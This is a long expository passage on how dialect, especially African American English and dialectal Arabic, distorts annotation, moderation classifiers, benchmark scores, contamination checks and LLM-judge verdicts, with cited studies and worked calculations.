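If annotators and classifiers react to a few words, a test maker could look for label errors around those words, but far more of the labels are suspect if they react to AAE grammar. Harris, Halevy and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Role of Grammar and Word Choice in Bias*, tested whether word choice or grammar affects classifiers trained on the 2017 and 2018 crowdworker collections. They replaced swear words and slurs in about 6,000 AAE tweets with milder words of similar meaning, such as "butt" for "ass".

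| Class | Original tweets | After replacement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Offensive (2017 collection) | 96.2% | 64.1% |
| Hate speech (2017 collection) | 2.5% | 1.9% |
| Abusive (2018 collection) | 67.8% | 51.0% |
| Hateful (2018 collection) | 27.9% | 5.5% |

Word choice matters, but its share of the effect is uncertain. When Harris and colleagues checked 50 of the new versions, only 78% were free of swear words and kept the original meaning. Bose, Pandey and Fund repeated the experiment in *[Re] Exploring the Role of Grammar and Word Choice in Bias*. They confirmed the direction of the effect but found that its size depended heavily on the list of replacements.

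To test the effect of grammar, Harris and colleagues searched 50,000 AAE tweets for words and phrases typical of four kinds of AAE grammar, such as "he be" and "don't never". The classifier from the 2017 collection labelled between 25% and 29% of the tweets in each group offensive, compared with 28% of all 50,000. They conclude that these kinds of grammar have little effect on the classifier's labels.

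This comparison can't settle the question, because the tweets without a listed phrase were also AAE. Many of them may contain AAE grammar that is not on the list, and matching phrases can't detect a missing "is". The groups would look just as similar if the classifier penalised all AAE grammar equally. Harris and colleagues recommend comparing AAE sentences with equivalents in standard grammar.

Some dialect expressions also contain swear words. In AAE, "his ass" can simply mean "him", and a person or program that treats "ass" only as a swear word will misread the phrase. In an example from Sap and colleagues' 2019 paper, the toxicity-scoring service Perspective API rated "I saw his ass yesterday" 95% toxic and "I saw him yesterday" less than 10%.

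### Newer systems

The classifiers trained in these studies are all outdated now. The 2019 ones used small neural networks or word counts, and Harris and colleagues used BERT. Recent work suggests that the problem persists, but it does not repeat the original tests on the latest moderation models.

In *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger*, Dorn, Chance and colleagues (2025) tested emotion detection, which can make the same mistake as moderation. They collected labels for 875 tweets from Los Angeles and used only the judgements of African American AAE speakers for tweets with many AAE features. GPT-4o-mini falsely detected anger 2.8 times as often in these tweets as in the others. For SpanEmo, an older emotion classifier, the false positive rate rose from 25% to 60%.

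On anger, joy and disgust, the models also agreed more with annotators who did not speak AAE than with those who did. The models would have looked better if the non-speakers had supplied the labels. However, only three annotators spoke AAE, and one or two of them labelled each AAE-heavy tweet, while the other tweets had more annotators. The two false positive rates therefore come from different labelling procedures as well as different dialects.

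For moderation, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, compared Perspective API with members of the groups that three slurs target. Six Black annotators read 100 posts containing the n-word and decided whether a moderation system should report each one, first supposing that the writer was Black and then that the writer was not. The researchers calculated the average distance between the service's score and the share of annotators who said yes:

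average distance = (1/n) · Σ |share of annotatorsᵢ − model scoreᵢ|.

For example, if two of the six annotators would report a post and the service gives it 0.75, the distance is |0.33 − 0.75| = 0.42. Over all 100 posts, the average distance was 0.42 when annotators assumed the writer was Black and 0.14 when they assumed the writer was not. The service's scores therefore matched annotators' judgements of the n-word much better when they assumed an outsider had written it. The sample is small, and the result concerns a slur rather than AAE grammar.

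In *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026) tested five open moderation systems in eleven languages. Two were current guard models, language models that check messages for harmful content. The test cases included harmful and harmless sentences with the same slur or swear word. In 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language, the system was worse than individual native speakers at telling the two kinds apart. More capable systems did better in nine languages but stayed near chance in Arabic and in Hindi written in Roman letters.

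They also found that if researchers report only false positives, a system can seem fairest to a language it handles badly. A system that can barely process a language may flag almost nothing in it, harmful or harmless. Two of the three researchers work for a company that sells safety software. The study did not test AAE as a dialect, and a test of current guard models on ordinary AAE posts labelled by AAE speakers is still missing.

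### Agreement falls as Arabic becomes more dialectal

In *Estimating the Level of Dialectness Predicts Interannotator Agreement in Multi-dialect Arabic Datasets*, Keleg, Magdy and Goldwater (2024) looked for signs of misreading in 15 sets of labels. In each set, speakers of different Arabic dialects had labelled randomly assigned sentences. The researchers scored each sentence with ALDi, a program's estimate of how far a sentence diverges from Modern Standard Arabic, from 0 for standard to 1 for strongly dialectal. The score does not identify the dialect. They sorted the sentences into ten bands by score and, for each band, calculated how often all the annotators of a sentence agreed.

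Twelve of the sets were for tasks such as detecting sarcasm or offensive language, and in eight of these, agreement between annotators fell strongly as the text became more dialectal. In the other three sets, which were for naming the dialect, annotators agreed more on strongly dialectal sentences than on moderately dialectal ones, presumably because the strongly dialectal sentences contained more clues.

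The fall was most consistent for the negative class, sentences that most annotators labelled as not offensive, not sarcastic, or neutral. Keleg and colleagues suggest that people have to understand a whole sentence to be sure it is harmless, while a single word can be enough to mark it as offensive. One comment in their data includes the Standard Arabic insult "you insect". All three annotators labelled the comment as hate speech, and they could have done so without understanding the rest of it.

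A small calculation shows what this could do to a test. Suppose that three annotators vote on each harmless sentence, and that each mistakes it for offensive 10% of the time in standard Arabic and 25% of the time in an unfamiliar dialect. If their mistakes are independent:

| | Standard | Dialect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All three say "harmless" | 0.9³ = 73% | 0.75³ = 42% |
| The majority says "offensive" | 3 · 0.1² · 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8% | 3 · 0.25² · 0.75 + 0.25³ = 15.6% |

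A model that never made a mistake would score about 13 points lower on the harmless dialect sentences.

Keleg and colleagues did not know which dialects the annotators spoke, so they could not check whether unfamiliarity with a dialect caused the disagreement. Al Hussen and Shormani's counts show that Arabic speakers use dialect more for personal and entertaining posts, and the tone of such posts may be harder to judge in any variety. High agreement does not guarantee correct labels, because annotators who rely on the same misleading word will make the same mistake.

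### Who should label, and what to keep

The most direct remedy is to have speakers of the dialect label the text. Keleg and colleagues cite two Arabic studies in which annotators identified sarcasm more accurately, and judged hate speech more leniently, in their own dialect. But suitable annotators can be hard to find. *AfriHate* (2025), a collection of hate speech data in African languages, recruited and trained native speakers because the usual crowdsourcing platforms did not have them.

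Keleg and colleagues propose sending only strongly dialectal sentences to native speakers of each dialect and letting speakers of any dialect label the rest. This could spare scarce annotators a lot of work, since more than half of the sentences in several of their datasets scored below 0.1 for dialectness. Strongly dialectal sentences should also be easier to assign to the right dialect. The risk is that a sentence can look standard but mean something different in a dialect, as "She been married" does in AAE.

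Telling annotators the likely dialect is cheaper than hiring annotators who speak it. It can stop them from treating an unfamiliar form as aggressive, but it doesn't explain what the form means. The dialect label may also be wrong. Sap and colleagues got their labels from a model that relies on vocabulary, so the model may mislabel standard English tweets containing words common in African American English.

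Keeping every annotator's label preserves information that a majority vote discards. If one of three annotators speaks the dialect and the other two misread a sentence in the same way, the speaker is outvoted. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) reports disagreement on 48.7% of the training posts in HateXplain, a hate speech dataset. In the test set, annotators disagreed on 68% of the posts whose final label was "offensive", compared with 36% of those labelled "normal". With the separate labels, researchers can compare a model with the share of people who chose each answer, as Chance and colleagues did. But if nearly all the annotators misread the dialect, those shares will be wrong too. Collecting several labels from language models that learned from such annotators' labels has the same problem.

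Researchers can instead try to prevent disagreement. *HateDay* (2024) told annotators to follow detailed definitions of hate speech strictly, and all three annotators agreed on 93.4% of tweets. This agreement is less impressive because the tweets represent an ordinary day on Twitter, and most are presumably easy to recognise as harmless. Strict rules also can't correct a misreading that all three annotators share.

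Test makers can report agreement separately for each dialect and label, since an overall figure can hide the pattern that Keleg and colleagues found, especially if most of the text is in the standard variety. They can also report who the annotators were. Sap and colleagues recommend recording annotators' attitudes as well as their demographics.

Changing the classifier does not fix the test. Xia and colleagues trained a classifier to ignore signs of AAE, which lowered its false positive rate on AAE tweets in the 2018 collection from 20.9% to 17.7%. On the 2017 collection the rate rose from 38.3% to 42.6%, but so few of its AAE tweets are labelled harmless that neither figure is good evidence of whether the method works.

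### When speakers of the dialect disagree

Chance and colleagues challenge the kind of assumption made in the example of the 1,000 posts, that exactly 100 are offensive. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when agreement is perfect and about 0 when it is no better than chance. On whether to report posts with the n-word, their six Black annotators had an alpha of 0.17 when they supposed the writer was Black and −0.06 when they supposed the writer was not. Alpha was below 0.34 for every question about the three slurs.

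These numbers may overstate the disagreement. Alpha can be near zero even when almost everyone gives the same answer, which may have happened with the supposed outsiders. The annotators also saw short posts without the writer's profile or the conversation around them. For one post about a "lemonade moment", one annotator read it as a reference to Beyoncé and another as nonsense. More context might have resolved that disagreement, but not one about whether anyone should use the word at all.

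Speakers agree much more on some questions. Dorn and colleagues' AAE-speaking annotators had an average Cohen's kappa of 0.71 for whether a tweet expressed anger, though with only three people this is a rough estimate. Some questions also have a right answer. For example, whether "his ass" means "him" in a given sentence is a fact about AAE, which an annotator can get wrong. But knowing the dialect does not settle whether a moderator should remove the post, because that depends partly on values.

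A test of understanding can use one answer per item if the annotators know the dialect. A test of moderation may have to compare the model's answers with the range of answers that speakers give. Dropping the posts that speakers disagree about would make scoring easier, but if they disagree about more of the African American English (AAE) posts than the standard English ones, it would also leave an unusually easy sample of AAE.

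## Checking whether a score can be earned without the skill

A test can have correct labels and still give a misleading dialect gap, because a model may find the answers without using the skill the test is meant to measure. Suppose a model answers multiple-choice questions by picking the option that looks unlike the others. The model will look robust to dialect because its choice doesn't depend on whether the question is in standard American English or African American English (AAE). Memorised answers can instead make the gap look too large.

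### Guessing the label from half of the item

The best-known examples come from natural language inference. For the datasets SNLI and MultiNLI, crowdworkers read a first sentence and wrote a second sentence for each label: one that the first makes true, one that it makes false and one that it leaves open. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta et al., 2018) showed that the workers' writing habits revealed many of the labels. In one example, the first sentence describes a woman selling bamboo sticks who is talking to two men on a loading dock. The true second sentence is vaguer ("at least three people"), the open one adds a motive (she wants to provide for her family), and the false one contains "not".

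Throughout SNLI, generic words such as "outdoors" are more common in true sentences, adjectives and statements of purpose are more common in open sentences (those that may or may not be true), and words such as "nobody" are more common in false ones. The instructions may have encouraged this, because their example described two dogs in a field as "animals outdoors" in the true sentence and added "to catch a stick" in the open one.

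A partial-input test can reveal such patterns, which are called annotation artefacts. Gururangan and colleagues trained a simple classifier on only the second sentence of each pair. It labelled 67.0% of SNLI correctly, while always choosing the most common label would give 34.3%. On MultiNLI's matched genres it reached 53.9%, compared with 35.4% for the most common label.

Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, ran a similar test on ten datasets, giving a classifier only the second sentence of each pair. The classifier did better than always guessing the most common label on six of them, by the widest margins where people had written the second sentences. On one dataset it got 86.6% right, while the best published system got 80.6% with both sentences.

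These classifiers are long out of date, but the MultiNLI sentences have not changed, and MultiNLI is part of VALUE, the African American English (AAE) test by Ziems and colleagues. If the AAE version keeps artefacts, such as words that hint at the correct label, a model can still use them, and the gap between its standard English and AAE scores looks too small. The gap looks too large if the conversion adds such words.

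In the VALUE experiment, RoBERTa's most common error on double negatives was to label a neutral pair a contradiction. "No" is a strong sign of contradiction in datasets like MultiNLI, so the extra "no" in "He don't have no camera" may have triggered an association RoBERTa learned from that dataset. Researchers could check this by adding a harmless "no doubt" to the standard sentences. If that caused as many false contradictions, AAE grammar would not be the problem.

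### How answer options hide a dialect gap

Multiple-choice tests have a similar weakness, which matters here because researchers may rewrite only the question, as Pan and colleagues did. Suppose that a model can answer a share s of the items from the options alone, and that it gets a share r of those right in both versions. On the other items, its accuracy is A in standard English and D in the dialect, so the true gap is g = A − D. Then

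standard score = s · r + (1 − s) · A

dialect score = s · r + (1 − s) · D

observed gap = (1 − s) · (A − D) = (1 − s) · g.

Suppose a model can answer 400 of 1,000 items correctly from the options alone in both versions. Of the other 600, it gets 480 (80%) right in standard English and 420 (70%) right in the dialect. Its overall scores are 88% and 82%, so a 10-point gap on those 600 items appears as a 6-point gap on the full test.

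The formula assumes that both versions have identical options and that misreading a question never leads the model to miss an answer it would have picked from the options alone. It also treats the gap on the remaining items as the true gap for the whole test. If the items with revealing options happen to have simple questions that are equally easy in any dialect, dividing the observed gap by 1 − s will overstate the true gap.

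A partial-input test gives an estimate of s. The researcher removes the question and measures the model's accuracy a on the options alone. If the model gets all the revealing items right and guesses blindly among k options on the rest, then

a = s + (1 − s)/k, so s = (a − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k).

Song and Park (2026), in *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes*, ran this test on 1,000 questions from each of four benchmarks. They replaced every word of the question with a blank token and left the four options in place. The first two columns below show their accuracies in percent, averaged over three open models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. The other two columns are calculated from the formulas.

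| Test | With the question | Without it | Estimated s | A 10-point gap looks like |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 83.4 | 26.7 | 0.02 | 9.8 |
| MMLU (57 subjects) | 60.2 | 32.5 | 0.10 | 9.0 |
| ARC (school science) | 91.4 | 40.5 | 0.21 | 7.9 |
| HellaSwag (continuing a description) | 73.3 | 58.0 | 0.44 | 5.6 |

A model that copes equally badly with a dialect on CommonsenseQA and HellaSwag would therefore seem much more robust on HellaSwag. Even if the models could not read a dialect at all, their scores would fall by only about 15 points on HellaSwag, compared with 57 on CommonsenseQA, unless misreading a question lowers scores more than not seeing it. The correction for MMLU is small, raising GPT-4o-mini's loss on AAE questions from 1.8 points to 2.0 if s is the same for that model.

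But s differs between models. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) tested 12 stronger models in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, and GPT-5 answered 55.7% of ARC questions correctly from the options alone. That gives an s of about 0.41, twice the estimate for the small models. If the true dialect gap were 10 points for both, the measured gap would be 5.9 points for GPT-5 and 7.9 for the small models. A stronger model can therefore look more robust to dialect just because it can answer more questions from the options alone.

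The same study argues that answering correctly without seeing the question is not always a flaw. Sometimes the models relied on a shallow cue, for example choosing "1.5" because it was the "messiest" number. But they often inferred a question, and when they then answered correctly, the inferred question matched the real ARC question 83% of the time.

Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026), in *BenchMarker*, therefore count an item as having a shortcut only if the models answer it from the options *and* fail to reconstruct the question. For TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, this lowers the share of suspect items from 83% to 6%. The rule is a sensible way to judge a benchmark's quality, but it gives the wrong estimate of s for a dialect test, because a model that reconstructs the question from standard English options has shown real skill without having to understand the dialect.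 The relevant figure for such a test is much closer to 83% than to 6%.

Researchers can also avoid the formula by comparing the two versions only on items that the model gets wrong without the question. Unlike selecting items that the model answers correctly in standard English, this does not build a loss into the result. These items may be harder than average, though, because their wrong options were attractive enough for the model to choose one.

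### Memorised answers that a rewrite makes useless

Contamination, the presence of test items in a model's training data, can make a dialect gap look larger than it is. Popular tests are public, including those from which ReDial took its standard items, while their dialect versions are newer and rarer. A model may therefore have memorized the answer to a standard item but have to work out the answer to its dialect version.

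Suppose that a model's skill alone would earn it 70% in standard English and 65% in a dialect, a true gap of 5 points. It has also memorised 200 of the 1,000 standard items and gets all of those right. The result depends on how often the dialect version brings the memorised answer back:

| Memorised answers recalled from the dialect version | Standard score | Dialect score | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
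| None | 76% | 65% | 11 points |
| Half | 76% | 68.5% | 7.5 points |
| All | 76% | 72% | 4 points |

If recall fails completely, the gap more than doubles. If recall is unaffected, the gap falls below its true size, because memorised items then have the same effect as items with revealing options.

*Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how much recall survives rewording. The researchers fine-tuned Olmo 3, a model with public training data, on half of MBPP, one of the programming tests in ReDial. Exact copies raised accuracy by 16.6 points on the problems in that half and by 2.4 points on the others. Near-duplicates, which differ in wording but need the same solution, raised it by 8.7 and 7.2 points respectively. The extra gain on the training half was therefore about 14 points for exact copies but only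 1.5 for near-duplicates, although each accuracy has a standard error of more than 3 points.

This suggests that rewriting test items removes most of the recall. But the researchers trained on reworded items and tested on the originals, whereas a model that has seen a dialect test's source items trained on the originals and is tested on the rewrites. A dialect rewrite also keeps names, numbers and often whole phrases, so it may prompt more recall than the researchers' near-duplicates did. According to *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation* (2026), earlier studies found that models can recall English text when prompted in other languages. If so, some recall should also survive a change of dialect.

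Training on either exact copies or near-duplicates of half the items in MuSR, a test of multi-step reasoning, raised accuracy by about 20 points on those items and by as much on the other half. The model had apparently learned how to solve that kind of puzzle instead of memorising answers. That skill would probably help with a dialect version too, so the training need not widen the gap between standard and dialect scores.

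No one seems to have published a test of these effects on pairs of standard and dialect items. The idea that contamination widens dialect gaps is therefore an inference, and the size of any such effect is unknown.

Research on contamination uses the same subtraction as research on dialect, but interprets it differently. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) compares models' scores on original items with their scores on paraphrases, and treats the difference as a sign of memorisation. If the paraphrase happened to be in AAE, another researcher would call the difference a dialect gap. A third version, a new paraphrase in standard English, separates the two:

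original − dialect = (original − paraphrase) + (paraphrase − dialect).

In the first row of the example, the model would score 76% on the original, 70% on the paraphrase and 65% on the dialect version. Of the 11 points lost, six come from lost recall and five from the dialect. *WinoWhat* (2025) already provides such paraphrases for WinoGrande, the pronoun test on which Lee and colleagues found unusually large losses.

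Searching the training data for test items is less reliable. Spiesberger and colleagues searched all of Olmo 3's fine-tuning data and 1% of its pretraining data, and found at least one near-duplicate of every problem in MBPP, a programming test. No standard filter removed more than 6.5% of the near-duplicates they found for MBPP and for CodeForces, a harder programming test. Most of these filters match strings of words or characters, so they would probably miss dialect versions of test items too.

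People without access to a model's training data can search the web for test questions instead, but the results are hard to interpret. In the *BenchMarker* audit, Balepur and colleagues found 45% of sampled MMLU questions online. Ten models averaged 85% on those questions and 75% on the rest. If memorisation caused the whole difference, and models could recall nothing once the questions were converted into dialect, memorisation would add about 4.5 points to the gap between standard English and dialect scores. GPT-4o-mini lost only 1.8 points on MMLU in African American English (AAE), so at least one of these assumptions is wrong for that model. The questions that people post online may simply be easier.

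*Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (November 2026) found no link between how much of the MultiNLI test was in the training data and how robust models were. The paper treats this as evidence against memorisation as the main explanation, but not as proof that the models had never seen the items.

Dialect tests can also leak into training data, which raises the dialect score instead. *Subtitle-Aligned Fine-Tuning of Whisper for Swiss German ASR* (2026) reports that the developer of a published speech recogniser had included a Swiss German test set in its training data. A rising score on a public dialect test is therefore weak evidence that newer models understand the dialect better.

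### A scoring list that matches the training text

A model asked to write dialect can earn points by using the exact words that a scoring program counts. Han (2026), in *Metric-Construction Coupling Inflates Measured Synthetic Dialect Recovery*, found this problem while testing whether artificial dialect text could replace real text in training. Large collections of Korean dialect conversation exist, but their licence forbids sharing them. Han's benchmark, KoDialectBench, therefore contains only a scoring program and codes that identify 1,000 items, which users rebuild from their own licensed copy of the conversations.

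The items cover five regions equally. The three tasks are turning a dialect sentence into standard Korean, naming a sentence's region, and turning a standard sentence into the dialect of a given region. Han fine-tuned copies of Qwen3.8-27B on real or synthetic examples of these tasks. The synthetic dialect came from rules that inserted markers (words and endings typical of a region), which Han had extracted from the training portion of the real collections.

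Recovery measures how much of the benefit of real data the synthetic data provide:

recovery = (synthetic − base) / (real − base),

where "base" is the score without fine-tuning. If the base model scores 20, the synthetic version 50 and the real-data version 60, recovery is 30/40 = 75%. The table compares Han's best synthetic version, which trained on 26,600 examples, with the real-data version, which trained on 8,600:

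| Measure | Base | Synthetic | Real | Recovery |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Comprehension: overlap with the reference | 50.7 | 69.5 | 80.1 | 63.7% |
| Naming the region: accuracy | 24.7% | 74.6% | 79.4% | 91.2% |
| Writing dialect: dialectness | 0.034 | 0.133 | 0.141 | 92.3% |
| Writing dialect: region match | 0.103 | 0.688 | 0.593 | 119.3% |
| Writing dialect: overlap with a human version | 45.2 | 59.0 | 64.2 | 72.4% |

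The overlap measures compare short strings of characters with a reference sentence. The other two measures depend on a list of markers. Dialectness reflects how many words in the output carry a marker, and region match reflects whether the markers fit the requested region.

Han traced the 119.3% to the scoring list, where every marker was also a form that the rules could insert. For example, all 12,790 scoring markers for Jeju were among the 13,913 forms that the rules could produce. The synthetic training text had therefore taught the model the words that earned points, so the 119.3% is not good evidence that artificial dialect teaches a model to write in the right dialect better than real dialect does.

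Han describes this overlap with a number called metric-construction coverage (MCC):

MCC = |V_eval ∩ V_construct| / |V_eval|.

V_eval is the set of forms that the scoring program counts, and V_construct is the set that the rules can produce. MCC is the share of V_eval that is also in V_construct, so if the program counts 100 forms and the rules can produce 80 of them, MCC is 0.8. In KoDialectBench, MCC was 1 for all five regions, which means the rules could produce every form the program counted.

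To test whether the overlap mattered, Han withheld 20% of the markers from the rules and used only those for scoring. The table compares recovery for two models that each trained on 8,600 synthetic examples:

| Measure | Rules with all markers | Rules without the withheld 20% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dialectness, withheld markers only | 91.8% | 8.1% |
| Region match, withheld markers only | 101.9% | 25.6% |
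| Comprehension | 64.2% | 67.6% |
| Naming the region | 71.3% | 73.3% |
| Writing dialect: overlap with a human version | 67.9% | 70.2% |

The marker scores collapsed, as expected for a model fine-tuned on text without those words, but the other three measures did not fall. If the marker scores had measured a general ability to handle dialect, comprehension or overlap with human dialect should have fallen somewhat too. The small rises in the last three rows are no larger than the differences between two runs that varied only in their random seed.

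The comparison is not perfectly controlled, because the two training sets shared only 66% of their source sentences. But training on a second sample of text without the withheld markers gave almost the same result, with 8.4% recovery on dialectness and 28.1% on region match.

Han also kept the models and their outputs fixed and changed only the scoring list. As MCC rose from 0 to 1, median recovery on dialectness rose from −54.8% to 84.8%. The negative figure does not show that synthetic training did harm, because at an MCC of 0 the real-data model beat the base model by only 0.015, and dividing by such a small number makes recovery very unstable. Across 200 scoring lists with no overlap, recovery mostly ranged from −191% to 10%.

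No Korean speakers judged the output, so it is unknown which model wrote the more natural dialect. The 72.4% from the overlap with human sentences is more credible than the 119.3%, but measuring overlap lowers the score of a correct dialect sentence that differs from the reference. Han suggests building a scoring list from an outside source such as a published dialect dictionary.

English tests can have the same problem, as when Ziems and colleagues trained and tested BERT on questions from the same converter.

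### Line breaks that identify the writer

Formatting can also reveal the answers. In *Measuring Artifact Reliance in Machine-Generated Text Detectors*, Voznyuk and Grabovoy (2026) tested a simple classifier on ten sets of scientific texts that researchers use to train and test detectors of AI writing. The classifier used 27 surface features, such as sentence length, punctuation and line breaks, but had no information about which words a text contained. Its macro F1 was at least 0.83 on every set and between 0.95 and 0.997 on three sets of abstracts from the preprint server arXiv.

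The human abstracts kept the line breaks of their source files, usually after about 76 characters, while most of the AI-written ones had much longer lines. In two of the three sets, every human abstract contained a double space, but about 2% of the AI-written ones did.

Voznyuk and Grabovoy then gave AI-written abstracts the layout of human ones without changing a word. As a control, they applied the typical layout of AI-written abstracts in the same way. For one public detector, the human layout reversed 42–58% more of its correct decisions than the control did. (The paper's abstract gives 20–27%, which matches the average drop in the detector's score.) In the one set where line breaks were typical of the AI-written texts, the effect went the other way, as expected if the detector was reacting to layout.

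Removing the artefact lowered scores at home and raised them elsewhere. The researchers trained RoBERTa on each set and tested it on all ten, first with the original formatting and then with uniform formatting:

| Macro F1 | Original formatting | Uniform formatting |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same set as in training, average | 0.981 | 0.907 |
| Other sets, average | 0.662 | 0.692 |
| Trained on arXiv abstracts, tested on four sets without the artefact | 0.333 | 0.652 |

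A detector that gives every text the same label scores 0.333. Models trained on the arXiv abstracts learned little besides the line breaks.

Uniform formatting reduced the average drop in score between home and other sets from 0.320 to 0.216, but 0.074 of that 0.104 reduction came from a lower home score. The artefact had inflated what Calderon and colleagues call the source drop, mainly by raising the score on the source domain. The same could happen in a dialect test if the standard text contains a clue to the answer that the dialect text lacks.

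The artefact also distorted the comparison between models. DeBERTa could not use line breaks because its tokenizer discards them. It scored between 0.69 and 0.77 on the three arXiv sets, where RoBERTa scored at least 0.995. A reader of those results might wrongly conclude that RoBERTa was far better at recognising AI writing.

Dialect tests often combine text from different sources, such as interview transcripts, forum posts and edited articles, which differ in layout, capitals and punctuation. Researchers could train a classifier to tell the standard texts from the dialect ones using only these surface features. If it succeeded, that would show that the two sets differ in more than dialect, though it would not prove that formatting caused a model's errors.

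### What each check can rule out

| Check | What a good result makes unlikely | What it can't rule out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Removing the question or first sentence | This model finds many answers in the remaining text | Another model does; a cue works only in combination with the missing text |
| Adding a new standard paraphrase | Lost recall explains the dialect gap | Recall survives both rewrites; the dialect version contains mistakes |
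| Searching the training data | The model trained on exact copies | It trained on reworded or translated copies |
| Withholding markers from synthetic training text | A shared word list explains the marker score | The output sounds wrong to speakers |
| Changing only the formatting | The model relies on layout | It relies on a cue in the wording, such as "Aight" at the start |

The result of a partial-input test holds only for the model tested. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) examines a set of legal questions after removing the items that one model could answer without seeing the question. On the remaining items, ten of twelve other models gained almost nothing from the options, but two still gained a lot. A weak model can also miss cues that a stronger one would find, as *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* warns about its own simple classifier.

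Deleting the suspect items may create new artefacts. Gururangan and colleagues point out that if researchers removed every contradiction containing "no" from an inference test, "no" would become a sign of the other two labels. They suggest balancing such words across the labels instead. A dialect test needs this balance in both versions, because a conversion that adds double negatives would upset it.

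Contamination checks also have to cover both versions of a test. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a study of Greek, checked its Greek and English tests for overlap with its training data. The English tests were clean, but 175 of 450 Greek logic items shared a 13-word string with the training data. Removing those items changed scores by 0.7 to 22.2 points, depending on the version of the model, so keeping them would have made both the scores and any comparison between model versions wrong.

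## Scoring generated text and using models as judges

A program can check a multiple-choice answer or run a piece of code, but it can't easily grade an open-ended reply. Two good replies may share almost no words, so scoring replies by their overlap with a reference would penalise many good ones. Human grading is slow and expensive, so many researchers use a model judge, a language model that scores each reply or picks the better of two.

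A judge that handles dialect badly distorts the results of every model it grades, and not always in the same direction. Suppose that a judge approves 95% of good replies and 10% of bad ones when the request is in standard English. When the request is in African American English (AAE), the judge sometimes misreads what the user wants, so it approves only 85% of good replies and 20% of bad ones. Three models that reply equally well in both dialects would get these scores:

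| Replies that are really good | Approved, standard | Approved, AAE | Apparent gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 78% | 72% | 6 points |
| 50% | 52.5% | 52.5% | 0 points |
| 30% | 35.5% | 39.5% | −4 points |

The best model looks the least robust to dialect, although none of the three models actually does worse on it. Comparing models doesn't cancel the judge's errors. Researchers would have to estimate the four approval rates by asking people who know the dialect to grade a sample of the same replies.

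It isn't enough to check that a judge is equally accurate in each dialect. Faisal, Rahman and Anastasopoulos (2024), in *Dialectal Toxicity Detection*, had three small models rate the toxicity of statements in 60 varieties from ten language groups. They defined dialectal consistency as 1 minus the average difference in accuracy between a standard variety and its dialects. It averaged 96%, but the judges agreed with human ratings only 49% of the time. A judge that picked ratings at random would score close to 100% for consistency, because it would be equally wrong everywhere. (Some of the disagreement may come from the test itself, since people had rated the English originals and software produced nearly all the other versions.)

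### Misspelled text and verdicts of bias

*When Noise Fabricates Bias* (Ryu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested how judges react to surface noise such as typos. Its benchmark, FABLE, has 3,822 responses by Llama 3.1 8B to questions that invite a stereotype. In one example, two named employees work a double shift and one is exhausted by noon. The question is "Who lacked the stamina?" The judge decides whether the response supports the first person, the second or neither. Ryu and colleagues count "neither" as neutral and the other two verdicts as biased.

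They altered the responses in five ways and compared each judge's verdicts on the altered and clean versions. The table shows the results at the noise level they consider closest to real user text. At that level, the typo condition alters about three words in ten. The last two columns count changes caused by typos.

| Judge | Changed verdicts, punctuation | Changed verdicts, "colloquial" | Changed verdicts, combined noise | Neutral to biased | Biased to neutral |
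| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 4 12B | 0.7% | 1.4% | 1.8% | 31 | 9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.7% | 2.1% | 2.1% | 30 | 24 |
| Qwen3 8B | 2.5% | 4.5% | 6.3% | 112 | 20 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.3% | 12.0% | 12.3% | 240 | 2 |

For Llama, typos turned neutral verdicts into biased ones 120 times as often as the reverse, raising its share of biased verdicts from about 45% to 51%. Random errors would also have turned many biased verdicts neutral, since nearly half of its verdicts on text without typos were biased. Ryu and colleagues suggest that a judge has to understand the whole response to conclude that it favours nobody, but can decide that it favours someone from one legible fragment. Keleg and colleagues gave a similar explanation for why human annotators disagreed most about harmless sentences in dialectal Arabic.

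The problem is much smaller for better judges. GPT-5.4's share of biased verdicts rose by less than 0.2 points with typos and fell slightly with combined noise. It changed 2% of its verdicts, but if its answers vary a little between runs, some of those would have changed on clean text too. Noisy text therefore inflates measured bias mainly when the judge is weak, and researchers may still choose weak judges because they are cheap.

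The verdicts are also limited as a measure of bias, because Ryu and colleagues did not check whether judges picked the person the stereotype would target. The typos can garble names too, so a judge may sometimes just be matching a misspelled name to one of the two options.

FABLE's "colloquial" condition does not test dialect. It uses the same informal spellings and stretched vowels as the informal condition, but replaces endings such as "lol" with particles from Singapore, Indian and West African English. One altered response contains both the West African *abi* and the Singaporean *lah*. The researchers deliberately left out dialect grammar, partly because they did not want to treat the grammar of a stigmatised variety as noise. The colloquial and informal conditions changed verdicts at similar rates (12.0% and 10.6% for Llama). Ryu and colleagues conclude that any departure from edited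 English makes a judge's verdicts less stable, whichever markers are used. But the two conditions share most of their changes, so the similar rates are weak evidence about the effect of the particles and no evidence about how the judges would handle real Singapore English.

### Judges that train other models

Developers also use judges during training. A reward model scores each answer, and training makes the language model more likely to produce high-scoring answers. If the reward model handles a dialect badly, the language model may learn the same fault.

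*Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested reward models on paired AAE and standard texts, using both machine-translated and human-written AAE. The models' accuracy in matching human preferences was 4% lower on average for the AAE texts, and they often scored AAE-like text below its standard counterpart.

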